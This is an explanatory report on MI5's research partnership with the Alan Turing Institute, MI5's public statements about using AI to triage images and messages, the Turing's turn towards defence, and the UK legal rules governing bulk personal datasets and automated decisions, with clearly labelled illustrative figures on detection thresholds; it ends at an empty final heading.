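# MI5's partnership with the Alan Turing Institute and its own use of AI

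## The partnership between MI5 and the Alan Turing Institute

MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service, has a research partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. The two organisations announced the partnership in August 2022, when it was already under way. Its stated purpose is to apply AI research to national security problems and to keep MI5's own AI tools up to date. The little public information about it comes almost entirely from a few official web pages, press reports from the time of the announcement and scattered mentions in the Turing's annual reports.

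MI5, formally the Security Service, counters terrorism, espionage and other state threats inside the UK, while MI6 gathers intelligence abroad and GCHQ intercepts communications. Much of MI5's work is making sense of material that has already been collected. On its web page *Analysing intelligence*, MI5 says that intelligence arrives in many formats and often leaves the picture incomplete. It employs analysts who react quickly to new reports, language specialists, and data scientists who work on very large datasets, and it says it is "increasingly making use of artificial intelligence" to support the work.

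The Alan Turing Institute, usually called the Turing, has its headquarters at the British Library in London. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes public money for research. It began with data science and added AI in 2017. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), in spring 2024 EPSRC awarded it £100 million in core funding over five years. Much of its work is unrelated to security, such as forecasting Arctic sea ice, simulating air traffic and studying cancer data with the drug company Roche. The institute is formally independent, but its core funding comes from the state, so ministers can put pressure on it, as one did in 2025.

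Most of today's AI is built with machine learning. Programmers give the software a large set of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts it until its answers fit them, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) describes a Turing project from December 2022 that used video from a government marine laboratory. The laboratory had hundreds of hours of footage of the sea floor and wanted to find the sea pens in it (colonies of small animals, shaped like old quill pens). It is very hard to write a rule for recognising a sea pen in murky water, but people can easily point them out, and a program trained on enough examples can find them in footage that nobody has watched. The team built a prototype in two weeks, and the laboratory estimated its accuracy at up to 95% compared with identification by eye. A program like this will still miss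 some sea pens and produce some false positives (other things wrongly flagged as sea pens). It is easy to see why the technique would appeal to a security service, which also has more material than its staff can look through, only a little of which matters.

### The 2017 programme and the 2022 disclosure

GCHQ was involved with the Alan Turing Institute before MI5. In August 2015 GCHQ (2015) announced an agreement in principle to work with the new institute, "together with the wider national security community", on methods of data analysis for open and commercial settings. A formal defence and security programme followed on 28 June 2017. Research Professional News reported that the Turing would collaborate with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, and that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl, the ministry's research arm) and Joint Forces Command would take part. It did not list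 MI5 as a participant. Mark Briers, the programme's new director, was to lead research on data-science methods, intelligent data systems, cyber security, and data privacy and trust.

By the summer of 2022 the programme was growing quickly. In June the Turing opened the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which does policy research. On 14 July, in the UK government's *Launching the Defence Centre for AI Research* (2022), Dstl and the Turing announced a centre for AI in defence. MI5's disclosure followed in August. The exact day is uncertain because the Turing's annual report gives only the month, and the journalists who covered the announcement wrote "today" or "this week".

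MI5's official reason for going public was that it wanted to work more closely with the Turing and the academics around it, according to ITPro's *MI5 reveals it has been working with an AI non-profit*. MI5 did not say what secrecy had prevented, but university researchers publish papers, hire openly and apply for grants, all of which are probably harder when they cannot name a government customer.

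The partnership, as described, was meant mainly to benefit MI5. According to Sims's *Partnership forged between MI5 and The Alan Turing Institute*, which gave the fullest account, MI5 could use the institute's research and expertise to build its own AI tools, and could keep up with the state of the art to respond to threats faster. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that the clues to those threats lay "hidden in ever-more fragmented data". The agency was already using AI, for instance to sort images that might show weapons, and it presented the institute as a source of help with ethics as well as technology.

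The benefit to the Turing is less clear. In the version of his press statement that UKAuthority printed, Adrian Smith, the institute's director at the time, said the announcement would help the two organisations work together more closely and keep AI playing "an important part in national defence and security". That would benefit the country more than a research institute. The usual attractions of such a deal would be hard real-world problems and a source of income, but neither side mentioned them. The wider public was also supposed to gain, because MI5 could now contribute "more openly" to the development of AI. MI5 repeats this on its standing page but gives no example there of a contribution it has made. The page also calls the Turing partnership "one of several" without naming the others.

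### Did MI5 join in 2017?

Two of the 2022 headlines put the start of the partnership in 2017, but the evidence for that date is poor. The Stack's *MI5 revealed as silent partner to Alan Turing Institute since 2017* opens by stating that the organisations had revealed five years of joint work. In the next sentence, however, the reporter writes that MI5 had been part of the defence and security programme "presumably since its establishment in 2017", so the date was a guess. ITPro also put 2017 in its headline, but its article, like Sims's, gives that year only for the programme's launch. UKAuthority did not mention 2017. The announcement probably described the partnership as part of a programme launched in 2017, and two newsrooms took the programme's launch date as the start of the partnership.

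There is also some evidence against the early date. The Alan Turing Institute's report for 2023–24 lists its strategic partners as GCHQ, Dstl, the Ministry of Defence "and more recently MI5". That wording would be odd if MI5 had been a partner from the programme's first day, but whoever drafted it may have been counting from the public announcement. MI5's absence from the June 2017 partner list is even weaker evidence, since a secret partner would not appear on a public list anyway. GCHQ's reference in 2015 to a "wider national security community" is consistent with some contact with MI5 before the programme existed.

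The partnership began before August 2022, when it was "ongoing" according to the Alan Turing Institute's report for that year. It seems more likely than not that it started after 2017, and claims that it started in 2017 rely on a headline.

### What MI5 and the Turing have not published

The public statements about the partnership include no budget, contract or memorandum of understanding, and they name no joint project. They also do not specify how many people work on the partnership, which side employs them, whether Turing researchers handle real intelligence data, who owns any resulting software, or how long the arrangement is meant to last.

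MI5 explains on its standing page that it withholds specific information about how it works because disclosure "could help our adversaries evade detection". This is a good reason for hiding what a piece of software looks for. It is a weaker reason for hiding the yearly value of an agreement with a publicly funded institute. (Staff numbers are perhaps in between, since a sudden rise in one speciality could give something away.)

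The Turing publishes more about its work for other security customers, such as Singapore's defence research agency, than about its work for MI5. It reports that its partnership with the agency, DSO National Laboratories, funds nine projects in counter-terrorism, disinformation and disaster relief, and it describes some of them. The Turing also has an Applied Research Centre for Defence and Security, which works on problems that need a fast answer and gives its partners software code and demonstration systems. MI5 would be a natural customer and may be one of these partners, but the Turing's annual report does not name them.

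### Later projects that name other agencies

Since 2022 the Turing has taken part in several national security projects with published details, but MI5 does not appear in any of them.

A CETaS study examined how AI could support strategic decisions on national security. The researchers ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to intelligence reports based on AI. They concluded that AI could help analysts process data faster and more accurately, but could also worsen familiar problems such as bias. When the UK government announced the results, it named the study's customers as GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers.

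The government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in 2024 to strengthen the country's cyber defences. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* puts initial government funding at £8.22 million and lists the partners as the Foreign Office, the science department, GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, Dstl, the Turing, the AI Safety Institute, two universities and the company Plexal. The article also describes "the intelligence agencies" as partners, but the only ones it names are GCHQ and its cyber security centre. MI5 may have no part in the laboratory, whose subject is closer to GCHQ's work. Embarrassment about MI5's connection with the Turing is an unlikely explanation for the omission, because MI5 had acknowledged their work together two years earlier.

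A third project sounds much more like something MI5 would want. AI Intelligence Triage and Acquisition Support for Human-centred Analysis (AiTASHA) aims to help intelligence analysts decide what to read. It grew out of a "sandpit", a week-long workshop where about 60 academics, government scientists and people with defence and security problems to solve developed research ideas together. AiTASHA was one of two ideas that won funding. The Turing leads it, with several universities as partners.

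The software would recommend which existing data an analyst should look at first and which new data would be most useful to collect next. Recommendations about new data could influence whom or what an agency decides to watch. In a July 2026 job advertisement, the Alan Turing Institute criticises existing tools for mostly finding and displaying patterns in data without enough regard for context, uncertainty, or whether an analyst could defend the resulting judgement. The researchers want to combine deep learning models for images and text with statistical models built around expert judgement, some of which team members had already developed for national security use. They say the AI is meant to complement analysts, not replace them. The institute refers to advances that would "underpin and enable a future" system, not to a finished product.

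The Turing puts the EPSRC grant at £1 million. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* describes a two-year programme worth £1.25 million and attributes it to Dstl's own funding partnership with EPSRC, which may account for the difference. The Turing, Dstl and *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts*, an announcement by the University of Warwick, which is involved in the project, all refer to the users as "defence and national security partners" without naming any. MI5 could well be among them, since it employs intelligence analysts, is a partner of the Turing, and has the problem that the project is meant to solve. But GCHQ and the military's intelligence staff fit that description equally well, and no source connects the grant to MI5.

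### The Turing's turn to defence in 2025 and 2026

Little is public about MI5's side of the partnership, but the Turing has changed a great deal, in ways that should make it more useful to a security service. In 2023 the institute decided to do fewer things under a strategy called Turing 2.0, which made defence and national security one of three "grand challenges", alongside health and the environment. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, to demand that the whole institute shift its focus to defence, national security and "sovereign" capability, which roughly means AI that Britain controls itself. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes Kyle as writing that "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented".

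In a reply published on 15 August, Gurr and the Turing's chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to "step up" defence work and to build closer relationships with the defence and national security communities at executive and board level. They also said that work on health and the environment would continue where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) also reports an allegation from employees that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not comply.

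Staff whistleblowers also complained to the Charity Commission that the leadership had misused public money and failed to deliver on the institute's mission, and some described a toxic workplace. The reported complaints were about management and the threat to funding, not about working with MI5 or any other agency. In a written answer to the House of Lords on 16 September, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the minister Lord Vallance said that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body to which EPSRC belongs, had passed an anonymous complaint to the Turing's own whistleblowing team and had not investigated it. Gurr later told the BBC that a third party had looked into every concern and found "no substance" in any of them.

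Innes left during the autumn, after three directors and the chief technology officer had left in the preceding months. At the end of October the Turing launched its new programme. Horton (2025), in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*, describes its main security project as a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack, alongside research on AI security, protective sensing and threat assessment. The institute kept separate missions for health and the environment, which cover digital models of patients' hearts and forecasts of weather and sea ice. The board also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, to advise on how the institute could best support the government's defence and intelligence aims. The Turing had "closed, spun out or completed" 78 projects that did not fit the new direction, but because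 that figure combines three different outcomes, it is impossible to tell from it how much research the institute cut.

The next day, 30 October, a member of the House of Lords asked how ministers would protect research outside defence. The minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on 12 November that health and the environment were still among the three grand challenges, and welcomed the chair's commitment to "doubling down on defence". She did not promise to protect any non-defence budget, and was less frank on the point than Kyle had been in his letter.

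The pressure continued in early April 2026, when UKRI, which funds the institute, published a midterm review of it. The review found scientific excellence, but UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", which appears to leave less room for the other two grand challenges than the October programme did. It also wanted outside scientific scrutiny restored and board seats for key stakeholders, whom UKRI did not name. UKRI asked for a plan by September for independent assessors to examine.

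Gurr left at about the same time to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and a new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. Williamson came from the government unit that builds gadgets for the UK's spy agencies. That background makes closer work with MI5 more plausible, but it is not evidence that any has begun. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarises an October interview with *The Guardian* in which Williamson said that "national resilience" would be the main focus, from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. Williamson also suggested that the Turing could build smaller, nationally owned AI models without trying to match the budgets of the big laboratories. Later that month the institute advertised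 for a senior scientist in "sovereign language modelling", at a salary of up to £115,000.

The institute's funding looks safer than it did in 2025. Its £100 million award of 2024 covers five years, and Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported on 30 November that a review had found "positive progress" on value for money, which UKRI had called unsatisfactory in April.

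## What MI5 says it uses AI for

Most of what MI5 has made public about its own use of AI comes from Ken McCallum, who became director general in April 2020. McCallum trained as a mathematician and had spent part of his time since 2018 on new technology and AI. Most years he gives a public speech on threats to the country, usually with a few sentences about MI5's own AI. He has named several tasks that AI can do for MI5, most often searching for photographs of guns. His annual speeches up to 2025 contain no figures for how well the software does any of them.

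### The statements from 2020 to 2025

At his first media briefing, in October 2020, McCallum said that "AI has massive applicability for our business." He explained that police can hold a suspect for 14 days after an arrest, and in that time somebody has to search the suspect's devices, which often contain terabytes of data, for evidence that will stand up in court. According to the BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020), AI could pick out photographs of guns or Islamic State flags far faster than people can, help translate long texts, and skip the empty hours of footage from a covert camera pointed at a door that rarely opens.

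It is unclear how much of this MI5 was already doing. The BBC described the searches of seized devices in the present tense, and HuffPost UK's *MI5 Chief Warns Of Growing Far-Right Terror Threat* mentioned a "growing use" of AI to detect terrorist plots. But Police Professional's *Terrorists look for different targets as coronavirus cuts crowds* (2020) reported that AI was "being considered" for sifting evidence, translating and reviewing footage. Perhaps some of the tools existed and others were planned, and the reporters differed on which were which. In his formal address that day, which HSToday summarised, McCallum said only that technology could tilt the odds in MI5's favour. He said speed mattered because more terrorists were choosing basic attacks that need little preparation, which leaves fewer clues and less time to find them.

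McCallum did not mention AI in his July 2021 speech, but he described the problem that MI5 would want it for. MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021) records that his teams decide every week which fragments of information point to a real risk. Most fragments are misleading or exaggerated, or they accurately report talk of violence that will never turn into a plot. Looking into one lead means leaving another alone. He expected a new operations centre, shared with the police and other agencies, to bring together "new data flows", and said he would probably say more about science and technology in the months ahead.

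When the Turing partnership was disclosed in August 2022, MI5 said it was already using AI to sort images for weapons, which removed some of the doubt left over from 2020. It did not mention translation or camera footage. McCallum said that year that data was becoming ever more fragmented, but he did not elaborate. A plot might, for example, show up as a photograph on one phone, a message on another and a purchase in a company's records, none of which means much alone. Adrian Smith of the Turing said in UKAuthority's *MI5 and Alan Turing Institute unveil partnership* that AI offered new ways to analyse growing volumes of such data.

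Three months later, McCallum's annual speech again did not use the term AI. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), he called better ways of obtaining and analysing data a "big push" and gave the Turing partnership as an example. He said MI5 valued data scientists and engineers just as it did investigators and the officers who run agents. He also said MI5 would "always keep our methods and techniques confidential", so the lack of detail is deliberate.

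In October 2024, Director General Ken McCallum said openly that MI5 uses AI but gave little detail about what for. According to MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024), the agency uses AI "lawfully and ethically, to detect threat amongst an avalanche of information". He added one sentence on cloud technology and one on privacy-enhancing techniques. The trade body techUK repeated all three statements almost word for word in *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024) and added nothing. McCallum's description of AI use was less specific than the 2022 announcement, which had named a kind of image. It was also broader, since to "detect threat" could include finding people whom MI5 does not yet suspect.

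The October 2025 speech was the most concrete of the annual speeches. In the text MI5 (2025) released, McCallum said that his teams used AI "across our investigations". He said they used it, for example, to trawl images automatically for "the one with a gun in it" and to search large volumes of messages between suspects for "a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot". He did not say whether the plot was a real case.

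Between 2020 and 2025, MI5 went from describing what AI could do to saying it uses AI routinely, and it added searching messages to the uses it described. The range of material it searches may also have widened. In 2020 the photographs came from the devices of people under arrest, while in 2025 they were "images we've collected", which could mean almost any image MI5 holds. The example of finding guns in photographs appears almost unchanged in 2020, 2022 and 2025. It is easy to defend, because few people would object to a security service looking for pictures of guns on a terrorism suspect's phone. McCallum said in 2025 that AI was making MI5 more effective and efficient, but he gave no measure of either and did not say who built the tools or how often they were wrong.

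The examples are all fairly modest. In April 2020 the defence think tank RUSI listed ways AI might help with intelligence analysis. They included recognising objects, translating, summarising video, and filtering material from bulk collection, all of which resemble uses McCallum has mentioned. RUSI also listed "behavioural analytics", which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data on what they do. It thought that none of these uses could replace human judgement, and that systems for predicting what an individual will do would probably be of limited value for assessing threats. None of McCallum's examples involves predicting who will become dangerous, which is some reassurance, but he has not said in these speeches that MI5 avoids such predictions.

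### How software might sort images for weapons

MI5's 2022 announcement, as ITPro reported it, gives the outline of the process. Software scans the images and triages them, and experts then assess whether any of them need further action. MI5 has not explained how the triage works, but most software of this type works in roughly the same way:

1. Images come in, for example from a seized phone.
2. The software gives each image a score for how closely it resembles the pictures of weapons in its training data.
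3. Images that score above a chosen threshold go to experts. Nobody looks at the rest unless there is some other reason to.
4. The experts decide whether the object is a real gun or a toy, a film still or a scene from a video game, and whether to do anything about it.

With a stricter threshold, the software sends the experts far fewer false positives but misses more weapons. The table shows this trade-off with invented numbers for a batch of 100,000 images, 100 of which show weapons. The review times assume that an expert spends five seconds on each image.

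| Illustrative figures | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon images that the software catches | 95% | 99% |
| Other images that it wrongly flags | 2% | 10% |
| Images sent to experts | 2,093 | 10,089 |
| Weapon images among them | 95 | 99 |
| False positives among them | 1,998 | 9,990 |
| Weapon images missed | 5 | 1 |
| Time to review the flagged images | about 3 hours | about 14 hours |

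Either setting saves a lot of work. One person would need about 139 hours to look at all 100,000 images, or more than 17 eight-hour days, which is longer than the police can hold the suspect. Officers also see fewer people's private photographs.

Even so, with the strict threshold only about one in 22 of the images the experts see shows a weapon, although the software is right about 98% of the images without one. Weapons are so rare in the batch that false positives far outnumber them even at a low error rate. If the batch held only ten weapon images, the same software would still send the experts about 2,000 false positives, and only about one flagged image in 200 would show a weapon. A figure such as "95% accurate" is therefore little help in judging how useful a tool is without the rate of false positives and some idea of how common weapons are in the material.

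Loosening the threshold finds four more weapon images but adds 7,996 images to review, which takes nearly three hours of an expert's time for each extra weapon found. That could be well worth the time if police have just arrested someone they suspect of planning a shooting. It would be harder to justify for every phone in every investigation, because the same experts could be working on another lead. Missing a photograph also matters less if the suspect took a dozen pictures of the same gun, since the software only has to find one.

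Human reviewers can correct many false positives, but they also make mistakes, and may make more after hours of looking at toys and umbrellas. If experts recognised 95% of the weapons among the 2,093 images from the strict setting, but only 90% among the 10,089 from the loose one, they would find about 90 weapons with the strict setting and about 89 with the loose one. The loose setting, which looks more cautious, would then do slightly worse. (These percentages are also invented, and the real effect could be smaller or larger.) The results therefore depend on the people as well as the software. A report from the Turing's own security research centre, covered in UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, found that machine learning could help analysts prioritise information. It stressed that much depends on the analyst's expertise,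 and that whoever introduces such tools needs to understand analysts' working conditions.

Experts also cannot correct mistakes they never see. In the strict example, five weapon images sit among the 97,907 that the software set aside. Checking a random thousand of those would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five, so finding none would prove very little. A better test is to run the software on a separate set of images in which people have already marked the weapons. That set has to resemble what MI5 collects. McCallum said in November 2022 that extremists were trying to get homemade and 3D-printed firearms as well as ordinary ones, and software trained mainly on pictures of factory-made guns might well miss those. MI5 says on its web page about analysis that it considers "the limitations of our training data", which is the right concern, but it does not describe any tests.

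Searching messages involves the same trade-off and is probably harder. A keyword search finds only the words typed into it, and plotters can avoid those words. Software that compares meanings could catch a paraphrase or a message in another language, but it would also flag jokes, song lyrics and angry boasts. MI5 has not disclosed which kind it uses. A person can usually tell quickly whether a picture shows a gun, but even after a message is found, deciding whether a threat is serious is still the difficult judgement that McCallum described in 2021.

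### Cloud computing and privacy-enhancing techniques

McCallum said in 2024 that cloud technology gives MI5 "faster access to vital insights". A cloud is a large pool of computers in data centres that many users share, each using as much as they need at the time. This suits sorting images, because the software can score each image separately. If one machine scored 50 images a second, a million images would take about five and a half hours, while a hundred machines could finish in a little over three minutes. MI5 would need that much capacity only now and then, for instance after several arrests on the same day. Storing material from different investigations together can also let analysts search it all at once, which would help if the clues are as fragmented as McCallum says.

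None of this makes the software more accurate or the experts faster. In the loose example, experts would still have 14 hours of images to review, however quickly the computers produced them. Keeping more material in one place also increases the potential harm if someone breaks in or runs a search they should not.

Privacy-enhancing techniques get an answer from data without revealing all of it. McCallum said they let MI5 work with the private sector "without either party sharing more than they need to", but he did not name a technique or a company. Private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists have in common, would fit his description.

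Suppose MI5 has the phone numbers of 200 suspects and wants to know which of them are among a company's five million customers. Handing over MI5's list would reveal whom it is investigating, while handing over the company's would expose millions of people who have nothing to do with the case. With private set intersection, each side scrambles its list with a secret key and sends the result to the other, which scrambles it again with a different key. The method gives the same result whichever key comes first, so a number on both lists ends up as the same string of characters. MI5 can compare the strings to learn which of its 200 numbers match. It does not learn the company's other numbers, and the company learns little more than the length of MI5's list.

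Another possibility is federated learning, in which several organisations train one piece of software together. Each trains a copy on its own data and shares only the resulting adjustments, so the images or messages stay where they are. This could help MI5 improve a weapon detector with examples it cannot collect itself. However, the adjustments can sometimes reveal something about the data behind them. Neither technique can determine whether a search was justified, so private set intersection will still match an innocent person's number if it is on MI5's list.

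### AI as a threat

McCallum also talks about AI that other people use and AI that might act by itself. These are subjects for MI5 to investigate, not tools it uses, though he sometimes covers both in the same few paragraphs. In 2025 he said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and that hostile states used it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyberattacks. He then turned to future systems that might escape human control. The Press Association's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) reported this as British spies starting work on "rogue" AI, although McCallum said he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

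Coverage of his speech on 13 October 2026 focused mainly on threats. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reported him saying that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, and that his greatest worry about misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported his concern that AI could make relatively unsophisticated attackers more capable if governments did not put effective guardrails in place. CNN did not mention MI5's own use of AI, perhaps only because its reporters did not find it newsworthy.

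In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre sits inside MI5, brings in specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute, and is meant to give the government a single agreed assessment instead of competing views from different departments. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, welcomed the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), citing how easily militant groups can now produce personalised propaganda.

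## The legal rules and ethical commitments that govern MI5's use of AI

McCallum said in 2024 that MI5 uses AI "lawfully and ethically", but he did not elaborate on either word. The law is public and detailed, though very little of it is specifically about AI. The only source on the ethics is a few sentences on MI5's web page about analysis, and most of what they promise is voluntary.

### MI5's own promises

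On that page, MI5 promises to analyse data only when necessary and proportionate. Analysis is necessary if it serves national security, protects the country's economic wellbeing from threats overseas, or helps prevent or detect serious crime. It is proportionate if the intelligence gained is valuable enough to justify the activity. MI5 also says all its analytical techniques are subject to "robust oversight". None of this goes beyond the law. The Security Service Act 1989 already limits MI5 to information it needs for its functions, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires proportionality. The oversight comes mainly from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which is required by law to approve and inspect the use of covert powers.

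Three other promises look voluntary. MI5 says it considers the limitations of its training data, requires everyone at MI5 to use technology responsibly, and works with internal and external partners so that all who create or use AI consider ethics. No statute imposes these duties in those terms, although a badly trained model could still lead MI5 to break the law.

The legal promises are the easiest to test, because a judge or inspector can take a single search and ask what it was for and whether MI5 could have learned the same thing less intrusively. An inspector could also test the promise about training data by asking for a tool's error rates on different kinds of material and for an example of a tool that MI5 changed or dropped because of those rates. Staff training records would at least show whether people had attended a course. The promise about ethics is the weakest because it commits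 MI5 only to considering ethics, so MI5 could keep it even if it went ahead over the objections of every adviser.

One favourable outside opinion comes from Lord Anderson, a lawyer and peer who wrote an independent review of the agencies' powers that the UK government published in June 2023. He wrote that the agencies' work on AI ethics had impressed him, and hoped that they could make more of it public. His opinion has some weight because his team had spent long periods inside MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, but it covers all three together and does not establish how good MI5's own work was.

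### The legal test for intrusion

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs most of MI5's digital powers, including intercepting messages, hacking devices and keeping large datasets. It has no separate permission for AI. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, written for the Turing's security research centre, found that the proportionality test stays the same whether or not an agency uses AI, though the questions may have to go deeper. Courts apply it in four steps, which the Supreme Court set out in a 2013 case, *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*:

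1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

MI5's public definitions of necessity and proportionality roughly match the first and fourth steps. They leave out the third, which asks whether less intrusive means are available, probably for brevity, but the 2016 Act requires whoever decides on a warrant to consider it. This step is particularly relevant to AI because there is often a choice between a broad search and a narrow one, or between a trained model and a simple rule.

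The law's main weakness here is that it concentrates on how agencies get data. In *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020), the RUSI study that GCHQ commissioned, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva pointed out that an agency might collect data for one kind of analysis and later apply a far more powerful one. They wanted agencies to reassess necessity and proportionality whenever that happens. Three years later, Anderson similarly thought that the law might have to pay more attention to how agencies use bulk data, and to fairness and discrimination as well as privacy.

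### Bulk personal datasets and the training of AI

A bulk personal dataset is a set of information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence agencies and are unlikely to become so. Passport records and telephone directories are examples. Part 7 of the 2016 Act requires MI5 to have a warrant to keep or examine such a dataset, but does not regulate how MI5 acquires it. Under an arrangement known as the double lock, the Secretary of State must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge, must then approve it. In urgent cases the judge can decide up to three working days afterwards.

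A warrant can cover a whole class of datasets, but datasets that include health records or certain other private information need a specific warrant. Analysts must record why they need to examine the data, though one record can cover a repeated task.

Anderson found the system slow. Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 typically took more than three months to go from identifying the need for a new warrant of this kind to getting judicial approval. He also learned that neither ministers nor judges had ever refused any of the three agencies a renewal. That may be because the agencies prepare their applications carefully, or because the check is not very demanding.

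The delays affected AI because agencies also use these datasets to train models. MI5 told Anderson's review that data it accesses under the 2016 Act can help it develop weapon detectors, which learn from images labelled by analysts. Anderson noted that an agency building a model uses the structure of the whole dataset and is not looking for anyone's individual record. It still needed a warrant, even for standard training data that commercial partners could use freely. Staff told the review that they sometimes spent months on the paperwork, and that delays could encourage them to train models on too little data. Limiting the data protects privacy but can make a model less accurate or more biased, so two of MI5's commitments conflict.

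The agencies asked for a lighter regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as news articles, podcasts and public records. MI5 estimated that about 20% of its bulk personal datasets would qualify. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International opposed any weakening of Part 7, whose safeguards they already considered minimal. Anderson was cautious but supported the change, largely because the agencies showed his team cases where delay had made them miss an opportunity. The agencies had wanted to authorise these datasets themselves, but he added a requirement for a judge's prior approval. In a House of Lords speech that July, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), he argued that those who protect the country must be able to use AI, within legal limits set by Parliament.

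### The lighter regime of 2024

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created this regime as Part 7A of the 2016 Act, in force since 14 October 2024. Whoever decides whether a dataset qualifies must consider all the circumstances, including the nature of the data, whether the people concerned made it public or consented to publication, whether it had an editor or a professional publisher, how widely known it is, and how much others have already used it. A leaked medical file on an obscure website should fail the test even though anyone could download it.

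| | Part 7 warrant | Part 7A authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Any bulk personal dataset | Only those with a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy |
| Who grants it | The Secretary of State | The agency's head, or an official acting for them |
| What the judge reviews | Necessity, proportionality and the purposes of examination | Whether the expectation of privacy really is low or absent |
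| When prior approval by a judge is unnecessary | In urgent cases | In urgent cases, or if the dataset fits a category that a judge has approved |

Under Part 7A, MI5 must still find its use of a dataset necessary and proportionate, but no outsider has to agree beforehand. This follows Anderson's recommendation to limit the judge's role. He also wanted the Secretary of State to authorise the categories, and suggested that agencies notify a judge of each dataset they put into one, but Part 7A requires neither. The agencies report once a year to the Secretary of State, who reports on the categories to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

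A category can depend partly on the intended use, so there could conceivably be one for training image detectors. Every dataset in it would still have to meet the privacy test, which might be difficult for photographs from the web because many of the people in them did not post them or agree to their publication.

If MI5 later discovers that part of a dataset was too private for Part 7A, it must stop using that part as soon as it reasonably can. MI5 can easily stop searching the data, but it may already have trained a model on it. The discovery does not make the earlier training unlawful, and Part 7A has no specific rule on whether MI5 may keep using the model. Babuta and colleagues describe a related academic dispute. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model, or work out whether a particular person was in that data, so some scholars compare such a model to a set of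 personal data. Others reply that the model contains only numerical parameters.

In June 2025 the government published a code of practice for the new regime, *Bulk personal datasets low or no reasonable expectation of privacy* (2025). A second code, *Intelligence services’ use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025), applies to datasets that stay with another organisation while an agency searches them, a practice Part 7 did not cover. Privacy International argued in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the drafts did too little to reduce ambiguity and the potential for arbitrary decisions.

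### Automated decisions

Under section 96 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, an intelligence agency may not take a decision that significantly affects someone if it relies entirely on automated processing of personal data. This would probably rule out automatically adding someone to a list that stops them from travelling, but it would not normally rule out sorting photographs for an expert who decides what happens next. The exceptions are for consent, contracts and, more importantly for MI5, decisions that the law requires or authorises. In that last case, section 97 gives the person affected a right to intervene.

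Under an amendment in force since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as "entirely automated", and the rule applies, only if the process gives no human being an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". For the police, the same reform instead uses the test of whether there is "no meaningful human involvement".

If an officer approves a hundred recommendations in ten minutes, an intelligence agency would probably still satisfy its test, because the officer had an opportunity to reject each one. A police force might fail its test, because six seconds per decision is hardly enough for meaningful involvement. Babuta and colleagues warned in 2020 that people might defer to software until its decisions were effectively automated, and the wording for the intelligence agencies does little to prevent that.

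Section 110, in the part of the Act headed *Intelligence services processing* (2018), also lets an agency set aside people's data rights, including those on automated decisions, if national security requires it. The same exemption covers most of the data protection principles and many of the Information Commissioner's powers. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) stresses that the processing must still be lawful. The UK government's factsheet, also called *Intelligence services processing* (2018), says the exemption applies only where necessary, and gives the example of not tipping off a terrorist suspect. That example justifies keeping a decision from the suspect, but not skipping review by MI5's own staff, who can do it in secret. An agency would need some other justification for leaving people out, such as an attack that software must block within seconds.

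### Does a machine intrude less than a person?

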